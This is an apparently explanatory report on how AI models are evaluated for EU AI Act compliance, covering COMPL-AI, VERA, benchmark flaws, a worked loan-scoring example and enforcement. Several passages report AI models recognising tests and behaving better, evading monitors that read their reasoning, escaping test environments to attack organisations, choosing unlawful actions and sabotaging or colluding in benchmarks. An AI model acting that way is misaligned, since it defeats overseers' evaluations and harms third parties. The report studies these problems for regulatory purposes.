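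The information that Article 53 requires model providers to give other companies matters most to the maker of a CV tool, who has to declare the tool's accuracy but rarely knows how the model was trained. However, the article doesn't specify which evaluations the provider must run. A score on university exam questions would count as an evaluation result, even though it is nearly useless for predicting how well the model reads CVs.

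Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". For many systemic risks no standardised protocol exists, and the article doesn't specify which test result would make a model too dangerous to release.

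### What the Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code written by independent experts, is the main source of detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies to those whose models pose systemic risk. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, these providers must always address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each of these providers describes its general approach in a safety and security framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release.

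The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations but leaves the choice of method open. Providers can use question sets, red teaming or uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. Suppose 20 of 50 volunteers complete a difficult laboratory protocol with the model's help, and 8 of 50 do so with only a search engine. The uplift is 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 41. A provider with a limit of 20 points could not tell from this study whether the model's uplift exceeds that limit.

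Evaluators need suitable expertise and enough time, computing power and access to the model. They must try to bring out its full capabilities, because a determined attacker would do the same, and they must reduce the risk that the model deceives them. Independent external evaluators must normally take part too.

The provider then compares the results with risk tiers it has defined, mainly in terms of capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, but the Code sets no numbers for them. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example framework with placeholder sections for developers to fill in.

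Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance only until a harmonised standard is published, and the Commission hasn't requested one for these models. Following the Code doesn't give a presumption of conformity, because Article 53(4) reserves that for harmonised standards. Providers that don't follow the Code must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

### COMPL-AI

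*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) provided the first technical interpretation of the Act for large language models, along with software for testing models against it. The team came from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. They combined the duties for general-purpose models with those for high-risk systems and sorted them under six ethical principles from the Act's recitals. This gave them 18 technical requirements, 12 of which they could connect to benchmarks. The table shows what they tested and the range of scores for 12 models, where 1 is the best score.

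| Requirement | Test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and predictability | Change the spelling, dialect or wording of questions; check answers for consistency | 0.53–0.90 |
| Cyberattack resilience | Try to make the model break its rules or reveal hidden instructions | 0.27–0.80 |
| Training data suitability | Measure toxicity and bias in the training text | Not run |
| No copyright infringement | Give the start of passages from copyrighted books and check the continuation | 0.98–1.00 |
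| User privacy protection | Ask for personal data, such as a named person's email address | 1 for all |
| Capabilities, performance and limitations | Test knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and coding | 0.48–0.91 |
| Interpretability | Compare the model's confidence with its accuracy | 0.61–0.98 |
| Disclosure of AI presence | Ask 74 questions to which the model must reply that it isn't human | 0.36–1.00 |
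| Traceability | Look for a watermark in the model's text | 0 for all |
| Absence of bias | Check for prejudiced answers and stereotypes | 0.65–0.86 |
| Absence of discrimination | Check whether judgements and recommendations depend on traits such as sex | 0.37–0.63 |
| Harmful content and toxicity | Try to provoke toxic text | 0.96–0.99 |

The other six requirements have no benchmark of their own. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate way to measure explainability or corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome). The provider fills in forms for the general description and the environmental impact, and the summaries of risks and of evaluations reuse results from the other tests. Guldimann and colleagues set no technical requirements for the principle of human agency and oversight, because they considered it a matter for the whole system.

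Some of the links between the Act and the tests are weak. The interpretability test, which the researchers link to Articles 13 and 14, measures only calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model could get a perfect result without being able to tell a recruiter why it gave a candidate a particular score. Corrigibility comes from Article 7, which lists it among the factors for deciding whether a use is high-risk, so it isn't clearly a requirement for models.

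To calculate the scores, the software averages the benchmarks for each requirement, then the requirements for each principle, then the principles. GPT-4 Turbo, the model with the highest overall score, got the following result for transparency:

(0.89 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0) / 4 = 0.71

The model scored zero for traceability. It had no watermark, and the researchers concluded that it failed to comply with Article 50(2), but its transparency score of 0.71 still looks respectable. They justify simple averages on the grounds that the Act doesn't rank its requirements, but that doesn't mean a good result on one requirement can make up for a failure on another.

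The order of the models also depends on how the software groups the scores. Yi-34B scores higher than Mixtral-8x7B when the scores are averaged by principle (0.75 to 0.74), but lower when they are averaged by requirement (0.68 to 0.69). The 12 models' overall scores by principle ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, so small choices like this can move a model several places.

The individual scores are more useful. The three models that did worst on robustness were all small, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The two models with the best overall scores scored only about 0.5 on discrimination. The perfect privacy scores, however, mainly show that the test was too weak, because the researchers had no access to the training data and had to guess which personal details a model might have memorised.

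Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI isn't official auditing software and that nobody should treat its results as legally binding. They also conclude that none of the models fully complied with the Act, mainly because the developers disclosed too little about training. They reached this conclusion in 2024, before the duties for these models applied, so it is better read as a warning than as a finding of infringement.

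### Later versions and the leaderboard

The project has since replaced many of its tests. In March 2026, the *COMPL-AI* page of ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI listed 27 benchmarks for nine requirements, including harder exams and a new test of whether models lie under pressure. Training data, copyright, privacy and traceability no longer had any benchmarks. The first version's tests didn't distinguish between models on these four requirements, so leaving them out is more honest than reporting perfect scores again. The developers describe the update as unfinished and plan to cover the Code's safety and security chapter.

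LatticeFlow's public leaderboard on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, *compl-ai-board*, was intended to make models easy to compare. In September 2025 its newest results were about nine months old, so an employer could not have used it to choose between current products.

COMPL-AI has been more useful for showing how modifying a model changes its test results. INSAIT and LatticeFlow used it to test two small models that DeepSeek had made by training existing Meta and Alibaba models to imitate its own larger one. The two ranked last on cybersecurity among all the models tested and were more biased than the originals, although they produced less toxic text. A company that retrains a model for its CV tool should therefore repeat the security and bias tests instead of relying on the original developer's results.

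### Can people read the scores?

At the bank BNP Paribas, engineers run the benchmarks, but managers without a technical background approve the models. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that shows these managers a score for each of COMPL-AI's 12 measurable requirements and lets them read the model's answers behind each score. The dashboard also records the energy each evaluation uses.

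The researchers ran five of the requirements on four small models. They combined four of the scores into a "Trust Factor", with weights of 35% for cyberattack resilience, 25% for toxicity and 20% each for privacy and robustness. For Mistral 7B, the calculation is:

0.35 × 0.500 + 0.25 × 0.596 + 0.20 × 0.728 + 0.20 × 1.000 = 0.67

Two of these four scores don't measure differences between the models. The privacy test scanned a set of artificial bank documents and never used the model, so every model got 0.728. The robustness test couldn't run properly, and a simpler substitute gave every model 1.000. Together the two scores contribute about 0.35, more than half of each model's Trust Factor. VERA labels the robustness score as a substitute, but a manager who looks only at the total wouldn't see that label.

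Scores with the same name can also be calculated differently. In VERA, a capabilities score of 0.8 means that the model passed an internal threshold on four out of five benchmarks, whereas COMPL-AI's capabilities score is an average of benchmark results.

Ten employees then answered factual questions about a completed evaluation, first from the raw files and then from the dashboard. They got 27 out of 60 right with the files and 42 out of 60 with the dashboard. The typical time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Everyone used the files first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, so the results may not apply to the managers VERA is meant for.

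Even with the dashboard, these specialists got 30% of the answers wrong. Seven of them could count the benchmarks that had run using the files, but only three could using the dashboard, because it combines several benchmarks into one score. A provider that sends test results to an authority should therefore put the number of tests, and any substitutes, next to the score.

### Why a benchmark score can mislead

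Benchmark questions are often public, and developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may have seen the answers. Evaluators can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that VERA also uses. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new questions, though the best models showed little difference.

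COMPL-AI's current list includes SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) recounts that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A provider can search its own training data for benchmark questions, but an outside auditor usually can't, so the technical documentation should include the results of that search.

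Benchmarks also become less useful when every model does well on them. All 12 models in the first COMPL-AI study scored at least 0.96 on toxicity, so the test could hardly distinguish careful developers from careless ones. More realistic tests can give very different results. LARA puts models in ten scenarios based on the AI Act and EU data protection law, such as unlawful manipulation or misuse of personal data. According to IT Brief UK, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, chose an unlawful course of action in 46% of cases. A near-perfect toxicity score doesn't rule out such behaviour, although ten scenarios are too few for a general verdict and developers have released newer models since.

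A model's score can also depend on how the questions are worded. Suppose five wordings of the same exam give scores of 78%, 81%, 82%, 84% and 90%. A provider could truthfully advertise 90%, although the average is 83%. The way answers are scored can also change the result. The first version of COMPL-AI scored some multiple-choice questions by the probability the model assigned to each option, while the new version scores the written answer. Its developers warn that results from the two versions aren't comparable, even for the same benchmark. Providers should publish the exact prompts and scoring method, and report the spread across several wordings.

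Test results can be misleading because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in normal use. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report that accompanies the model, found more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. It also found that the model was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

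Testers can count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, but this gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They can learn more by running the same task twice, once in an obviously artificial setting and once with material from real work. If the model misbehaves in 1% of the artificial cases and 4% of the realistic ones, the artificial test probably understates the risk. This problem is especially serious for benchmarks, because many of their questions look nothing like real work. Benchmarks also omit some of the dangers that matter most for Article 55. For instance, *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) found no questions about evading human oversight in the benchmarks it analysed.

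### The first enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Later that month the Commission used its new powers for the first time to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

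Two incidents made the assessment of general-purpose models more urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. The AI Office had judged the documents that both companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

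According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up in November by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This last question is central to Article 55's evaluation requirement, because an evaluation is of little use if the model can hide what it is doing.

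*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. The Commission could point out that Article 55 requires providers to address risks that may stem from "the development" of a model. The companies could answer that Article 2 excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. The outcome may depend largely on whether the models involved, or earlier versions of them, were already on the market.

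So far the AI Office has relied on what the companies disclose. In an open letter to EU leaders, several civil society groups and researchers objected that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. The AI Office already has the legal power to evaluate a model itself if the provider's information is insufficient, according to RGPD's *Article 92*. It can also appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

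This is a stronger check than most high-risk systems face before they go on sale. But the AI Office's experts would run into the same problems as the company's own testers. If they could only send questions to the model, they would struggle to tell whether those questions were in its training data or whether it had recognised the test.

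## What does a complete mapping look like for one system?

Annex III covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, so the provider of a loan-scoring model must complete every step from legal clause to evidence. In this example, a software company sells banks a model that estimates the probability that an applicant for a consumer loan will default within two years. The banks refuse applicants whose estimated probability of default is 15% or more. All figures are illustrative.

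The company sets its metrics and thresholds before testing, as Article 9(8) requires. Its main test uses 20,000 loans that banks issued in the year after the training data ends. Borrowers defaulted on 1,600 of them. In the table, the figure in brackets is the less favourable end of the 95% confidence interval, and a row passes only if that figure meets the threshold.

| Property and clause | Objective | Metric | Method | Threshold | Result | Remaining doubt |
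|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency to deployers (Art. 13) | Loan officers interpret scores correctly | Share of correct answers about realistic cases | 40 officers read only the instructions, then answer 10 questions each | At least 85% | 91% (88%): pass | Officers may read less carefully at work |
| Explanation to applicants (Art. 86) | Refusal letters name a factor that mattered | Share of letters where changing that factor reverses the decision | Change the factor in 500 refused applications and score them again | At least 95% | 98.6% (97.1%): pass | A true reason may not justify the refusal |
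| Accuracy (Art. 15(1)) | The model catches most defaults but refuses few reliable borrowers | Sensitivity; share of reliable borrowers refused | Score the 20,000 loans | At least 65%; at most 16% | 70% (68%); 15% (15.5%): pass | Nobody knows whether people refused in the past would have repaid |
| Calibration (Art. 15(1)) | Predicted risks match actual default rates | Largest gap in any of five risk groups | Same loans | At most 2 points | 0.5 points (1.9): pass | A recession would raise default rates in every group |
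| Robustness to missing or shifted data (Art. 15(4)) | The model still works with gaps in the data and a year later | Sensitivity | Delete two random fields per application; separately, score the next year's loans | At least 60% in both tests | 68% (66%) and 66% (64%): pass | Applicants may leave out the fields that count against them |
| Resistance to manipulated applications (Art. 15(5)) | Applicants can't get a loan by overstating their income | Attack success rate | Raise the declared income by up to 20% in 1,000 refused applications | At most 5% | 22% (25%): **fail** | Applicants may also falsify other entries |
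| Leakage (Art. 15(5)) | Nobody can tell whose records trained the model | True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Membership inference on 10,000 people in the training data and 10,000 others | At most 0.5% | 0.2% (0.3%): pass | A stronger attack may succeed |

The company set these thresholds itself, so the technical documentation has to justify them. For example, the company requires a sensitivity of 65% because the banks' existing scorecards reach 62% while refusing the same share of reliable borrowers. It allows a 5% success rate for manipulated applications because that is roughly how often false incomes get past loan officers today.

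Article 86 may be the wrong clause for the second row. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already provides a right to an explanation. Article 18(8) entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of any automated processing and its effect on the decision.

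The test in the table would still be useful under the directive, but it might not be enough. Górski wants banks to justify a refusal much as a court justifies a judgment, by setting out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules and the argument that connects them. A letter that says only "your income is €3,000 too low" could pass the company's test without meeting Górski's standard. The bank can probably justify its policy of refusing applicants with a risk of 15% or more, but the exact income at which a learned model's output changes will be much harder to justify, because nobody chose that figure.

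The robustness test covers only one extra year. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a longer test using 1.35 million loans. The researchers trained on loans issued before 2010, then evaluated each year from 2010 to 2018 separately. The United States had no recession in those nine years, so even a good result on this longer test would not resolve the doubt in the calibration row.

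### What can the company do about the failed row?

Of the 1,000 refused applicants, 220 could get a loan by overstating their income by up to 20%. Good results in the other six rows can't make up for this. The company also can't raise the threshold to 25% now that it has seen the result. It has four options.

The company could **retrain the model** with manipulated applications added to the training data. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three kinds of model on data from Lending Club, an American lending platform. The four attacks it used could change only the entries an applicant controls. Training against one attack made a model much more robust to that attack and similar ones, but helped little against random corruption of the data. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection and preserved performance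 on honest applications. The company should therefore train on several kinds of manipulation and hold back at least one other kind for the final test.

Retraining has a limit, however. Suppose one applicant earns €36,000 and another earns €30,000 but declares €36,000. If their applications are otherwise identical, any model has to give them the same score. Adversarial training can only make the model rely less on declared income.

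The company could narrow the intended purpose by selling the model only for use on applicants whose salary goes into an account at the bank, where the bank can see the real figure. It would then have to repeat the tests on this group. If the group accounts for 60% of the loans and defaults equally often, the test data contains only 960 defaults, and the margin of error for sensitivity grows from 2.2 to 2.9 points. People new to the bank would need another way to apply.

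The bank could add a safeguard by asking for a payslip whenever the model would have refused the applicant at an income one-sixth lower, which is the true income of somebody who overstates it by 20%. If this check catches nine out of ten false incomes, the attack success rate falls to 2.2%, with an upper bound of 3.3%. The system would then pass, although the model would still fail on its own. The company would have to put the check in the instructions for use and test it with forged payslips. It would also need an alternative for self-employed applicants, who don't have payslips.

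**Not releasing the system** is the right choice if forged payslips get through too easily and the company can't find a narrower purpose that works.

The safeguard is probably the best option because it solves the problem without making the model less accurate. But it affects two other rows. The loan officers need new questions about when to ask for a payslip, and some refusal letters will have to name the payslip as the reason.

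### When fixing one property worsens another

The simplest way to pass the manipulation test would be to remove declared income from the model. Lying about income would then have no effect, so the attack success rate would fall from 22% to zero. But income also helps predict defaults. Suppose that without it, the model catches only 61% of defaults while still refusing 15% of reliable borrowers. It would miss 144 more of the 1,600 defaults and fail the accuracy test.

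The company could lower the cut-off to bring sensitivity back to 70%. If the model then refuses 22% of reliable borrowers instead of 15%, it would turn away about 1,290 more people in the test data who repaid their loans. Neither cut-off meets both accuracy thresholds, so the company has to find another solution or justify different thresholds for a new version.

Better explanations can also make manipulation easier. If a letter tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of €35,000, she knows exactly what figure to enter next time. Leaving the figure out would make the letter less useful to honest applicants. With the payslip check, the bank can keep the figure and still catch most false claims.

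### A published test of a credit model

Published attempts to apply the Act are usually less complete than this example. The Scania case, for instance, reported no test values. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) gives values and thresholds for a credit model. The researchers trained the model on a public dataset of 1,000 German loans and wrote five checks into a file that software runs automatically during training. The lead researcher founded the company that develops the software.

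Four of the checks passed. The fifth, which compared outcomes between age groups, failed with a ratio of 0.286. The threshold was 0.50, and a ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment. The researchers then adjusted the training data, which reduced the difference between men and women to 1.2 percentage points. The age disparity remained because the adjustment targeted only gender. The researchers write that another round of work would have to fix it before the system went on the market.

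The tests that the model passed are less convincing. Its accuracy was 79.5%, above the threshold of 70%. But 70% of the loans in the dataset are good, so a model that approved every loan would also reach the 70% threshold.

The ratio between men and women is 0.818 in the results table, just above the threshold of 0.80, but 0.787 elsewhere in the paper, which would fail. The second figure appears to compare the shares of bad loans, 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. Comparing the shares of good loans would give about 0.90. Readers can notice this only because Cilla Ugarte and colleagues published the underlying rates, which is a good argument for their approach. Their format also has a field for the reason behind each threshold, but somebody still has to check whether the reason is good. The five checks don't cover calibration, manipulated applications or leakage.

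### Certifying an emotion recognition system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tested, improved and reassessed an AI system in an art installation where a webcam reads the viewer's face and a film changes with the viewer's emotions. They followed the Fraunhofer catalogue, which starts from possible harm.

An earlier assessment had found gaps that the researchers couldn't close, because nobody was maintaining the original software. So they rebuilt the model, tested it, improved it and completed the catalogue's questionnaire again. They assessed only two of the six dimensions, reliability and fairness. They didn't have enough time to examine others that also carried a medium risk.

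The rebuilt model recognised four emotions with 54% accuracy. Testing showed that its average confidence was about 27%, barely above the 25% of a random guess. This wasn't in the documentation. The original training data also had no information on age, sex or ethnicity, so nobody could check whether the model performed equally well across those groups.

Autischer and colleagues don't report hours or costs, but the improvements took substantial work. They added a third dataset, used software to label the people in the images by demographic group, and simulated poor lighting and head coverings. The network grew from about 1,700 parameters to more than 300,000. In *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), Forster, Autischer and colleagues later described the catalogue's process as documentation-heavy.

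The improved model reached 68% accuracy, above its target of 60%, and the researchers concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions. Part of the gain may come from the test images, which also changed. There are stronger objections to the conclusion:

- Average confidence rose to 79%, which the researchers count as an improvement in reliability. If this is the average for the whole test set, the model is now overconfident by more than 10 points. Before, it was underconfident.
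- For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 46%, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers couldn't find more training data for this group and accepted the gap because older people aren't the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that other uses would require a solution.
- They describe the differences between men and women (3.6 points) and between ethnic groups (up to 7.9 points) as acceptable, but don't give a numerical limit.

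The exercise also couldn't establish that the system complies with the Act. The researchers point out that the catalogue isn't a harmonised standard and doesn't replace the conformity assessment. Another obstacle is that emotion recognition is one of the biometric systems in Annex III, which need a notified body until harmonised standards or common specifications exist.

### Choosing tests in a sandbox

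Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* presents open-source software for organising the technical tests in these sandboxes. The process begins with a questionnaire about the system, its sector and the people it affects. A language model turns the answers into a standard profile. Users can correct this profile, and have had to because the model sometimes chose the wrong sector or left out affected groups.

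A technical tester, not the software, chooses the tests from a catalogue in consultation with the provider, using filters such as the type of system and the property to assess. The authority can require a minimum set. The developers acknowledge a conflict of interest, since a provider that influences the choice can make its product look good by leaving out a difficult test. To address this, the selection is recorded in the final report so that the authority can see what is missing.

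Ten tools were available at the time of writing, covering language models and conventional machine learning. The loan-scoring company would find tools for classification performance, data drift and explainability. It would apparently have to add its own tools for manipulated applications and leakage.

So far the developers have reported one pilot. An Italian start-up had built a chatbot that helps organisations assess data protection risks in English, French and Italian. The testers ran two tests. One measured the chatbot's resistance to prompt-based attacks, and the other, written for the pilot, measured how well it completed its task across models and languages. In the first test, a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks worked. The start-up added safeguards, and the chatbot did better when the testers repeated the test. The results became an appendix to the sandbox's official exit report.

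This outcome is useful to the start-up, but the paper doesn't report how many attacks succeeded in either run. The second run used the same benchmark as the first, so the safeguards may work less well against new attacks. The pilot used only the parts of the software that combine and present results. The testers ran both tests outside the software and didn't try its questionnaire or tamper-evident log. Technical, legal and domain experts also interpreted the same results differently, and better software can't resolve that disagreement.

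### Can a language model judge the file?

Someone has to review the test evidence, and *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a compliance assessment can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. The paper tests whether language models could do part of this work.

Real technical documentation is usually confidential, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional systems in eight high-risk uses, including credit scoring. Each excerpt concerned one of Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a violation. Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, then rated the excerpts, with three of them scoring each one from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

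The experts agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about a credit-scoring system under Article 9, scoring it 1, 5 and 5.

Ten language models rated the same excerpts, and their ratings were compared with the median expert score using weighted kappa, a similar measure that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.86, and was within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest model, o3 mini, scored 0.62 and was more lenient than the experts on 54% of the excerpts. Leniency is the more dangerous error if a provider uses the model to decide whether its file is ready. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh made it less lenient but reduced its overall agreement with the experts.

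The best result doesn't mean that Gemini was more reliable than a lawyer, because a median of three ratings is steadier than any single rating and so easier to agree with. The median also hides disagreement among the experts. For the credit-scoring excerpt, the median is 5, so a model that answered 5 would count as agreeing perfectly, even though one expert considered a violation very likely.

All ten models are old, and current ones may do better. Newer studies have tested related tasks. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) examines how well AI assistants answer questions about the Act. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) offers a dataset for testing whether software puts systems in the right risk class, although legal experts still have to validate it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines how much of the law existing compliance checkers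 cover.

A model that reviews files accurately could help the loan-scoring company find a missing threshold or an unexplained test before an authority does. But Marino and colleagues couldn't test whether a model would detect a false result, because the systems in their excerpts don't exist. If the company's file reported an attack success rate of 2% instead of 22%, the text could look entirely compliant, and an auditor would have to repeat the test to find the error.

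## For which requirements is there no accepted method?

The loan-scoring company specified what to change, what to count and which results to accept, so an auditor who doubts its figures can repeat its tests. For several of the Act's requirements, nobody has yet written a comparable specification that other experts accept, for reasons that differ by requirement.

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| No metric | How accurately an AI agent allocates scarce housing assistance |
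| A metric without a threshold | The share of a system's errors that human overseers catch |
| A method that works only for some models | A proof that small changes to the input can't alter the output, which is feasible for small networks but not for large language models |
| A method whose validity experts dispute | A benchmark for "fairness" |
| A method that needs access the assessor lacks | A search of the training data for benchmark questions |

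An agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of an agent that allocates housing. The agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, so several decisions can be defensible and a tester has no single correct answer to score against. COMPL-AI's developers had a similar problem with explainability and corrigibility.

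The errors that overseers catch are easy to count, but *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough" on which to base a pass mark. The European Commission (2025) reported that many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to, and that those for fairness and bias may give a false sense of certainty. The validity of faithfulness measures is also disputed, because some rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

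One requirement can have several of these gaps. The best searches for backdoors need the model's weights, some work well only on small models, and none can rule out a backdoor.

### What the popular benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how well existing benchmarks match the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code lists 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and nine propensities (what it tends to do) that providers should consider. The study took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with the categories it tests, allowing several labels per question.

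| Category | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 54% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 29% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 19% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.01% |
| Power-seeking | 15 | 0.01% |
| Self-reasoning | 11 | 0.01% |
| Autonomy | 5 | under 0.01% |
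| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Collusion with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Conflict with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives 61.6% for hallucination and 31.2% for reliability. Both are averages of the six benchmarks' percentages, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count as much as the 115,700 from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

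Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that language models misclassify some questions and that the wording of the prompt affects their answers. They compared Gemini's labels with those of experts on 597 questions and found good agreement (a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities). They also argue that Gemini assigned labels too readily, which would make the real gaps larger. For example, it labelled 6,649 text-only MMLU questions as tests of images or sound. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used four language models to sort cybersecurity questions, with similar agreement among the models, and treats the labels only as estimates.

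Keywords can mislead such models. In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026), a language model's accuracy in judging regulatory scenarios fell from 74% to 27% when the texts were full of suitable keywords. That was a different task, but some of Gemini's labels also look wrong. It labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, which is very unlikely because they are expert-level academic questions.

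The experts' check provides little evidence about the rare categories. If 31 of 194,955 questions concern cyberattacks, a sample of 597 will usually contain none. The corpus also seems to include questions that nobody uses to score models. MMLU's public files contain 99,842 auxiliary training questions, and the researchers could only have reached the total of 115,700 by counting them.

The zeros are nevertheless believable, because one would not expect a school exam to test whether a model can self-replicate. They depend more on the choice of benchmarks than on the sorting. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used, and they note that developers also commission confidential evaluations. The study therefore shows that popular general benchmarks are nearly useless for Article 55, but leaves open whether better tests existed.

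### What newer tests have added

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks published since 2023. Several address categories that had no questions in Bench-2-CoP. RepliBench has 86 tasks on self-replication, SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can sabotage its work without a monitor noticing, and ColludeBench tests for secret collusion between agents. METR had already published RE-Bench, a set of tasks for automated AI research, in 2024.

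A category can have a test and still have no accepted method of assessment. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in simplified test environments, and none is mainly about robustness. Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the rankings (a Kendall's W of 0.10, where 1 is complete agreement). Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks cover three different risks. For example, a model may refuse harmful requests and still follow instructions hidden in a web page. But a provider can't use a good result on one benchmark as evidence about the others.

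*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, which it assigned to the Code's four mandatory risks. The study reworded each item in four ways and also placed it in a simulated work setting. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when only a model's worst response to each item counted. Part of this fall comes from the scoring method itself. If each response has an independent 90% chance of being safe, all five will be safe only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

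Emmerson and colleagues say that assigning benchmarks to risks was a matter of judgement. A human checker found that 83% of the sampled rewordings still tested the same harm, and the share was lowest for manipulation. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes cybersecurity tests as quite mature but manipulation tests as at an early stage. Almost all the questions behind Bench-2-CoP's figure of 88.2% coverage for manipulation are about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

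### What researchers test in transport

Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026), in *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, examined research papers instead of benchmarks. Their search for work on language models in urban transport returned 125 publications, of which they kept 35. They scored each paper on eight requirements derived from the Act, although their abstract mentions nine. A score of 1 means the paper doesn't mention the requirement, 3 means a one-off test and 5 means full integration into development.

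| Requirement | Article | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Defined accuracy metrics | 15 | 3.03 |
| Robustness and resistance to attack | 15 | 1.57 |
| Cybersecurity protection | 55 | 1.17 |
| Adversarial testing | 55 | 1.11 |
| Attack tests of the whole pipeline | 9 | 1.09 |
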